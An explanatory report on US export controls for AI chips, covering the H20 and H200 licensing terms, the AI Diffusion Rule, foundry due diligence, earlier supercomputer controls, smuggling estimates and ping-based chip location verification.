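The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 without changing the published thresholds. Jensen Huang then personally persuaded Trump to allow it in return for the 15 percent share of revenue. By late August the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025). Nvidia hoped for $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 sales that quarter if the restrictions eased, but sold about $50 million. The Chinese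 government, which was not part of the deal, had meanwhile come to oppose the chip on security grounds.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. Earlier rules had required licenses for China and for countries through which chips might reach it. This one required a license for advanced chips everywhere and then made exceptions. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could buy almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Most other countries had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s:

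790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward the quota. Large American cloud providers could build data centers without using the quota if they met security standards, kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one quota country. The rule offered access to chips in return for security and a limit on how much compute could be placed abroad.

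Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced a large chip sale to a Saudi company. The administration preferred to negotiate access country by country, which gave it more to offer in each negotiation but left other buyers without a published quota to plan around.

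### The terms for the H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

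The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by total processing performance (TPP), but The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* gives an estimate of about twice the performance. The figures probably differ because of the task. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip runs a trained model, and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.

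BIS reviews qualifying applications case by case instead of presuming denial, but only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so on paper it can get the chip more easily at home than abroad. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which stops chip makers from designing another special version for China.

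The volume cap limits exports of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of what the applicant has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule counts product shipped and the legal text counts combined total processing performance (TPP), but both give the same limit for identical chips. The American total covers shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application, so a company that had sold a million H200s at home could send 500,000 to China, even if most of the American sales were a year old. The cap therefore allows the most exports for older chips that sold well in the United States.

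The supply condition is stricter. The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or take foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced generation for US users. The condition resembles the backlog clause of the GAIN AI Act, which the White House had opposed. The main differences are that the exporter certifies compliance to BIS in private and that American buyers have no right to claim the chips. Nvidia was short of supply for much of 2026 and still sold licensed chips to China. It may have used existing stock, which takes up no new foundry capacity, or BIS may have read the condition loosely.

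Several conditions concern the customer. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and give BIS the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for identifying its own users. If the buyer rents out compute, the applicant must list intended remote users from China and seven other places. It must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees. A chip maker can collect these promises before a sale, but it will have trouble learning whether a Chinese cloud provider has kept them.

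Before export, each shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory, which may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It checks the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed against the license application. This should catch chips that are more powerful than the license allows, but it cannot show who will use them later.

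### What the government took and what Nvidia shipped

The government's price rose from 15 percent of revenue for the H20 to a 25 percent tariff on the H200. The 15 percent share was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for license applications. A tariff, by contrast, applies to imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the deal required Nvidia to ship the chips through the United States, where the government could collect the tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The testing rule also requires the chips to pass through the United States.

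The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 included the H200 and other Hopper products (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). If the 25 percent tariff had applied to the full price of all these sales, the government would have collected about $600 million.

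Few of the chips seem to have reached Chinese data centers. Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reporting that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. The $2.4 billion can't cover all the chips in Hong Kong, because that would be $4,000 a chip, a fraction of what an H200 costs. Nvidia must have booked most of those sales in other quarters or not at all.

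The H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as the H100, so the stock in Hong Kong is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI used about that much compute at the end of 2025.

Beijing's refusal to let the chips in may be enough to explain why Nvidia stopped the shipments in November 2026. In CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone suggested instead that Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. Huang had resigned the week before, amid scrutiny of the company's export compliance, and the board brought him back on November 23. According to Mathur, Nvidia had also asked to sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, but the administration did not approve the request.

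### What a foundry must presume

Controls on sales work only if the foundry knows what it is making. A contract may stop it from examining a customer's design, and it can be hard to work out a chip's performance from the design file. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. In October 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made component inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC could not legally supply Huawei.

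Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip from its finer production processes (the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer) is a data center AI chip that needs a license. Many ordinary chips also come from these processes, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

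- an "approved" or "authorized" company designed the chip
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the product has fewer than 30 billion transistors
- an approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Transistor count is a less informative measure of a chip's computing power than TPP, but a foundry can check it without trusting the customer.

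Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Boeing and the payments company Block. Authorized designers have not been vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry sends this information to BIS every quarter with a customer questionnaire covering, for example, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. In exchange for regular reports on the customers it knows least about, BIS gives TSMC a clear way to serve most customers without a license.

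Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers could originally keep it until April 13, 2026, without applying for approval. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved that date to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer that has applied can keep authorized status for only 180 days. BIS extended the deadline to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications.

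### The AI Overwatch Act and the defense bill

BIS can change all these terms without a vote in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would limit that freedom. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, wrote the House version and modeled it on US arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, and Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

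Congress's veto is weak because a president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to stop the sale. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. The notice period would still delay sales and expose them to public argument.

The activist Laura Loomer objected that the bill would take control of chip exports away from Trump and give a future Democratic House a say in them. Sacks endorsed a similar criticism, but Mast called Loomer's case "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Nvidia and AMD later asked the administration to press Congress to drop the chip restrictions from the defense bill, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

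The Senate version, led by Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, goes further with its temporary ban on Blackwell-class chips. The ban as reported would leave case-by-case review of the H200 in place, because that chip is one generation older. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so the ban would change little at first. But if he changed his mind, neither he nor BIS could offer those chips in a trade negotiation.

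By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate text included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The House text had no comparable chip provisions. The White House added clauses on Chinese use of overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act but did not endorse the bill.

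Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from congressional leaders on December 3, Eastland reports. On December 4, negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip provisions are much more likely to pass as part of that bill than as separate bills.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up Chinese chip making

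Critics have argued since the first rule that Chinese suppliers would fill any gap that American companies left. A member of Congress passed this warning to BIS in comments on the 2022 rule. In August 2025 Huang estimated that China's AI market was worth $50 billion to Nvidia and growing by 50 percent a year, and said that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China. That October he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The money Chinese companies spend on AI chips at home goes largely to Huawei and other local designers, which can use it for research and better software.

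Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei can't make enough chips to use this opportunity. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three times that many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Kessler was defending his own agency's policy, and a 2025 estimate is a poor guide to Huawei's output in late 2026, but Chinese companies' behavior also suggests a shortage. When the United States restricted their use of overseas data centers in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue the following year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were less than $10 billion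 a year, which suggests that much of Chinese companies' demand had moved abroad. Nvidia expected no loss of total revenue, because other buyers were waiting.

The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the finding is right, Chinese labs still preferred American hardware enough to find a way around the controls. The patterns don't show how many chips the developers used, or whether they smuggled or rented them abroad, so the study is little help in judging how much the controls slowed anyone down.

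The H200 episode gives mixed support to Huang's argument. Beijing kept out chips that its own AI companies wanted, which suggests that it, like Huang, believes American sales take customers from Huawei. But Beijing's refusal also weakens the case for selling to China, because American chips can't hold back Huawei if the Chinese government won't let them in. Part of the current shortage in China therefore results from Beijing's choice rather than US controls.

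Extra demand helps a Chinese chip maker only if it can produce more chips. To do that it needs lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and production experience, and the United States restricts the first two as well. Controls on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while controls on equipment and memory limit how many it can serve. China was also subsidizing its chip industry before October 2022, so the controls don't explain all of its progress since then. The available figures are fairly good evidence that the controls have left Chinese labs with less compute, but much weaker evidence that the controls have sped up Chinese chip making.

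## The earlier controls on supercomputers

The United States was licensing exports of powerful computers in the 1980s, long before it licensed AI chips. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other major manufacturer, to coordinate sales of supercomputers to third countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), explains that the agreement dealt with non-Communist buyers because CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export-control group, already restricted sales to Communist countries. Officials worried most about nuclear weapons and missiles, because a country with data from past nuclear tests can use a fast computer in place of some further tests.

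### The arrangement with Japan and the sale to India

The early rules restricted who could use supercomputers as well as which countries could buy them. Nationals of countries on CoCom's list could not access one, even in the United States or Japan. By August 1985 Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications for this reason, according to the State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), a record of a secret meeting.

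In June 1991 the United States and Japan tightened the arrangement. According to a White House statement, they required strict safeguards for sales to countries of concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and promised to consult each other before each such sale. Consultation made it harder for a buyer to play one supplier off against the other. But they did not always agree on what counted as a supercomputer. When the United States alone raised its threshold in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own by less.

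Many of the controls had to be negotiated with the buyer, as they were when India bought an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Talks on safeguards were deadlocked for a year. Washington had asked for Americans to operate the computer and for the right to inspect it without notice, and India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model. The United States and Japan agreed on rules for competing over the sale, and Washington soon complained that Japan was breaking them.

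The two countries signed an agreement on the sale in October 1987, along with guidelines for later computer exports (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). India's weather center, NCMRWF, inaugurated its single-processor Cray X-MP in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that the machine remained under "direct US security" until 1994. Some American presence seems to have continued after the 1986 concession, although the phrase could mean government guards, Cray's own staff or some other form of supervision.

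Cray officials said the safeguards worked, according to a press account reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). As evidence, they cited complaints in the Indian press that American "highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers off the weather center's computer. The complaints are good evidence that the safeguards stopped people who asked for access openly, but they provide little evidence about whether an approved user could have run a forbidden program.

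### What a buyer had to promise

By the 2000s BIS had a standard form for these promises, called a security safeguard plan. The buyer signed it as a condition of the export license. Under the version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the buyer had to

- keep the computer in a secure building with round-the-clock security monitoring
- approve each user, change passwords at unpredictable intervals and remove any program that broke the license conditions
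- keep logs of who used the computer for at least two years
- get permission before moving the computer, upgrading it or linking it to others to raise its performance
- block remote users unless BIS had authorized them
- let US officials inspect the site on short notice and analyze the programs, logs and list of users.

About 90 percent of licenses for countries such as China and Russia carried the standard plan, according to the *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For military buyers, universities and especially powerful machines, BIS usually wanted the buyer's government to certify the plan as well. Remote users who could run any program might have to sign an addendum for each site.

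The license conditions were much stricter than their enforcement. Commerce Department officials told the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring (*Export Controls*, 1998). They regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's job, but an exporter that wanted to sell the same customer its next computer had little reason to look hard for violations.

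### How the threshold rose from 195 to 190,000

Whether a computer needed a license depended largely on its composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like total processing performance (TPP) for AI chips, CTP was calculated from hardware specifications. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast the computer fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its CTP by a factor of two.

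The table lists the main US thresholds by date of announcement. From 1996 the thresholds varied by country, and the later rows are for "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | License needed above (MTOPS) | Buyers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All foreign buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All foreign buyers |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
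| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002, the threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Processors improved so fast that a fixed limit soon covered ordinary products. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored 408 MTOPS in 1998, more than twice the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them.

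The 1996 increase relied on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that some computers could not be effectively controlled. These included machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and the study expected them to include machines of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. One reason it gave was that buyers start replacing a model about two years after its launch, and the manufacturer then loses track of the old machines.

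GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence that such computers were uncontrollable. It found few foreign suppliers, and these were based in countries with similar export controls. It concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American sources without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that "foreign availability" was a Cold War concept that made little sense in open global markets. GAO was asking whether another country would sell the computer, while Commerce was asking whether a determined buyer could get one somehow. A computer diverted through American resellers is available in Commerce's sense, but this could be a reason to police resellers instead of raising the threshold.

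Industry forecasts directly influenced the later limits. In August 2000 manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and the administration set the threshold at 28,000 based on that forecast. The threshold rose to 190,000 in 2002, reportedly because a popular 32-processor server using Intel's Itanium chip scored 190,000.

Computer companies argued that lost exports would give foreign competitors more money for research and so shrink the American lead in technology. McLoughlin and Fergusson put US exports of computers and components to China at $780 million in 2004, about 3 percent of the total, and license applications for computer equipment, software and technology at only $35 million. The companies could reasonably say that the market would grow, but there is no sign in these figures that the controls were holding the industry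 back.

National security received less attention in these decisions. A 1997 law required the president to report on all military uses of computers up to each new limit. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known uses. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO again asked for more thorough analysis after the limit rose to 190,000.

### Checks after shipment

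The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer in Tier 3 was civilian or military. Approved licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports grew many times over. Many exporters lacked the information to classify buyers, particularly those in China, and some listed a reseller as the end user. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

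Congress responded in November 1997 with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and several agencies had ten days to object. Commerce had to check each computer after the sale, normally by sending an official to see it. The rules took effect in February 1998.

In the first year, Commerce completed 104 of the 390 required checks, or 27 percent, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Commerce reported that all 104 were favorable, but this partly reflected which checks it had finished. An unfinished check had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Almost two-thirds of the 286 unchecked computers had gone to China, which had refused all such visits until 1998. The act set no deadline for the checks, and by January 2002 the backlog was about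 700, including some machines no longer powerful enough to need a license.

Even a completed check mainly established where the computer was. Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was being used for, and that the visiting officials had no specific training in computers. An expert could find out more from the machine's internal records, but this would be expensive and intrusive. A visit was therefore unlikely to catch a buyer who left the computer in place and ran weapons calculations on it at night. If the buyer moved it to a weapons laboratory, the chance of a completed check in the first year was roughly one in four, and probably lower in China.

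Failing a check also had few consequences. In 2004 GAO's *Export Controls* concluded that the checks gave only "limited assurance" that buyers were using sensitive goods properly. A company that failed might face closer scrutiny the next time it applied for a license, but it could still get one.

### Clusters and the change of measure in 2006

By 2000 a buyer could get supercomputer performance without buying a controlled computer. Engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for Tier 3, using parts that anyone could buy. India's Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research had also built a cluster. Officials at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did automatically. Clusters were therefore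 a usable but inferior substitute for a supercomputer, and GAO called the export controls "ineffective".

GAO, the Defense Science Board (a Pentagon advisory panel) and the think tank CSIS all recommended dropping MTOPS. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls altogether, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

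Governments changed the measure instead. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that succeeded CoCom, adopted adjusted peak performance (APP), and BIS put it into US rules on April 24, 2006, as described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). APP counts additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of operations per clock cycle by the clock rate and by a weight, then adds up the results:

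APP = Σ (operations per cycle × cycles per second × weight).

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) multiplies the peak speed of a computer's processors by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a series of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Suppose a computer has 16 ordinary processors, each performing 4 operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles per second. Its peak speed is 192 billion operations per second, and its APP is 0.3 × 192 billion, or about 58 billion. With vector processors of the same speed, its APP would be three times as high. The formula therefore favored machines built from common processors over specialized supercomputers. A buyer could also still link many computers that were each below the limit.

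APP would also be a poor measure of an AI chip, because AI training relies heavily on operations much shorter than 64 bits. US rules now use both APP and TPP. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a safeguard plan with license applications for high-performance computers going to Tier 3 countries, and it required applications for AI chips to state the chips' combined TPP.

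### What carries over to AI chips

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) sets out three conditions that make controls on computers worth having. Some important military problems must require the computers, some countries of concern must be able to use them for such problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. The third condition is the most useful for comparing supercomputers with AI chips.

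Few companies made supercomputers, as is true of AI chips today. The United States needed only Japan's cooperation in 1984, but it now depends heavily on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips. The strongest competitor outside the cooperating countries was also further behind in the 1990s than Huawei is now. US officials believed that China's own supercomputers reached about 2,500 MTOPS in 1998, and they were based on American technology.

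Like the supercomputer controls, the controls on AI chips use a measurable threshold and face similar pressure to raise it. The January 2026 rule on the H200 allowed sales well above the main limit, but unlike most of the supercomputer increases, it kept the license requirement, so the government still sees each sale.

The supercomputer rules controlled complete machines, but the processors inside were increasingly the same ones used in office computers. AI chip controls apply to the processor itself, and AI labs have to link thousands of these chips anyway. Linking weaker, uncontrolled chips defeats the controls only if a buyer can get enough of them and make them work together efficiently. This is harder than it was in 2000, because ordinary personal computers are a much worse substitute for data center AI chips than they were for supercomputers.

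The supercomputer controls are least useful as a guide to AI chips when it comes to the scale of sales. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 high-performance computers, with a combined speed of just over 15 million MTOPS, or 15 trillion operations per second. A single H100 is more than 60 times as fast as all of them together, although its operations are on shorter numbers. The Commerce Department could not check 390 computers in a year, and Hong Kong had more than a thousand times that many H200s in 2026. Inspectors can see thousands of chips in one visit to a data center, so the number of sites matters more than the number of chips. But inspectors have to know which site to visit, and a smuggler can split a shipment of chips among many buyers much more easily than a Cray supercomputer.

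## Tracking chips after they are sold

An export license names a chip's buyer and user, but the chip can still end up with someone else. Location verification means confirming where a chip is after its sale, either by visiting the site or by having the chip respond to a signal. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring it for exported AI chips, and Nvidia had just begun requiring it of some foreign customers.

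### How many chips smugglers move

Foundries make most AI chips outside the United States, where American law enforcement has trouble intervening. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives someone a chance to divert it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made both points to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

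Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and others may have gone undetected. A New York broker pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore (El Español, *A la caza del chip de IA*, 2026). AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that $300 million worth of AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

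To estimate the total number of smuggled chips from the known schemes, researchers have to guess what share of smuggling is undetected. If the known schemes involved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling undetected, or a million with nine tenths undetected. Feldgoise considers both shares possible.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, first used simulation to estimate how many chips are smuggled. CNAS (2023) made assumptions about the size and success rate of likely smuggling operations, and its estimates ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The highest estimate, about 4 percent of world production in 2025, came from the case most favorable to smugglers. CNAS later estimated that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500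 mdd* (2026). The Institute for Progress, another think tank, has since assumed that smugglers will take 4 percent of the chips that American companies planned to produce in 2026, or 276,000. Its working assumption is about the same share that CNAS treated as an extreme case in 2023.

Using a statistical model, Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). That is roughly 2 to 11 percent of the world's AI compute at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third, and possibly most, of China's AI compute. These figures can't be compared directly with those from CNAS, because one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100.

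Trade and procurement records give much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that gets most of its money from the US government, used them to trace some of the routes into China. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that were named in the documents, and smugglers have good reason to leave those names out.

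Import statistics are harder to interpret. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia rank third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world in AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. He takes this as a sign of smuggling. Some of these chips are surely smuggled, but these countries also have data centers that openly rent compute to Chinese companies.

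There is also some direct evidence of restricted chips in China. In October 2026 the security company Lava searched for monitoring software that data centers had left exposed to the internet. It found 4,724 Nvidia chips at addresses that appeared to be in China, 374 of them from the Blackwell generation. Lava cautioned that a proxy can make a chip elsewhere appear to be in China, and that the finding did not establish any violation.

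Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a nonfactor". In a statement reported by The Vanguard USA, a spokesperson said that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", without saying of what. If Nvidia counted the $2.5 billion server case in full, the total would have to be more than $500 billion, over four times its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The bigger problem is that court cases include only the smuggling that investigators caught. Nvidia also said the diverted chips were tiny compared with the compute China already has, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of a third. The estimates are too uncertain to establish how much smuggling there is, but they suggest it is unlikely to be a "nonfactor".

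### What a signal's delay can prove

The best-known way to check a chip remotely depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, with Japan and China as its case study. It is usually called delay-based or ping-based location verification, and it works like this:

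1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which establishes which chip replied.
4. The server converts the time between question and answer into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signal has to travel both ways, so with speed *v* and round-trip time *t*, the distance *d* satisfies

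*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Suppose the server receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending its request. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so the chip is within 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of that speed, so the limit would be about 1,000 km if the signal went only through fiber. But a smuggler could use a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so the strict limit is still 1,500 km. The real distance is usually well below either figure, because cables take detours and the chip needs some time to sign.

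If the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, a 10-millisecond reply rules out China. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A 30-millisecond reply doesn't rule out China, because the strict limit is then 4,500 km, which includes Guangzhou and Shanghai. But a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is in China either, since it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Repeating the test helps, because only the fastest reply matters, and servers in several cities can narrow down the area further.

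A chip's owner can slow its reply down but cannot speed it up. Erich Grunewald, one of the CNAS researchers, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that this lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. Routing a Shenzhen chip's reply through a proxy in Malaysia could defeat Lava's search of internet addresses, but it would only add to the delay.

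The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's reply within about one millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. The chip may take longer than that just to sign the reply.

The chip's signature matters as much as the timing of its reply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the private key the main security issue. Someone who extracted the key could load it onto a cheap computer in Malaysia and have that computer answer the location checks while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

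A chip can't respond to a signal while it is packed in a crate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists shipping and warehousing as the gap in the method's coverage, and much diversion happens before anyone installs the chips. US authorities have filled part of this gap by hiding tracking devices in shipments they consider at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

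A smuggler can also keep the chips off the internet permanently. The server's operator then knows only that the chips are not responding, which could mean theft, a broken cable or a customer who has not plugged them in yet. A tracking rule therefore has to specify how long a chip may go without responding before its owner must account for it.

### Pings, inspections and sworn inventories

In September 2026 Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools, and geolocation, including GPS and pings. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and that every other method fell short on security.

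The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions and calculated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections did not outperform pings in any of them. This is fairly strong evidence that pings are more cost-effective, but all the scenarios come from one model, and nobody has yet compared the two methods on a real population of exported chips.

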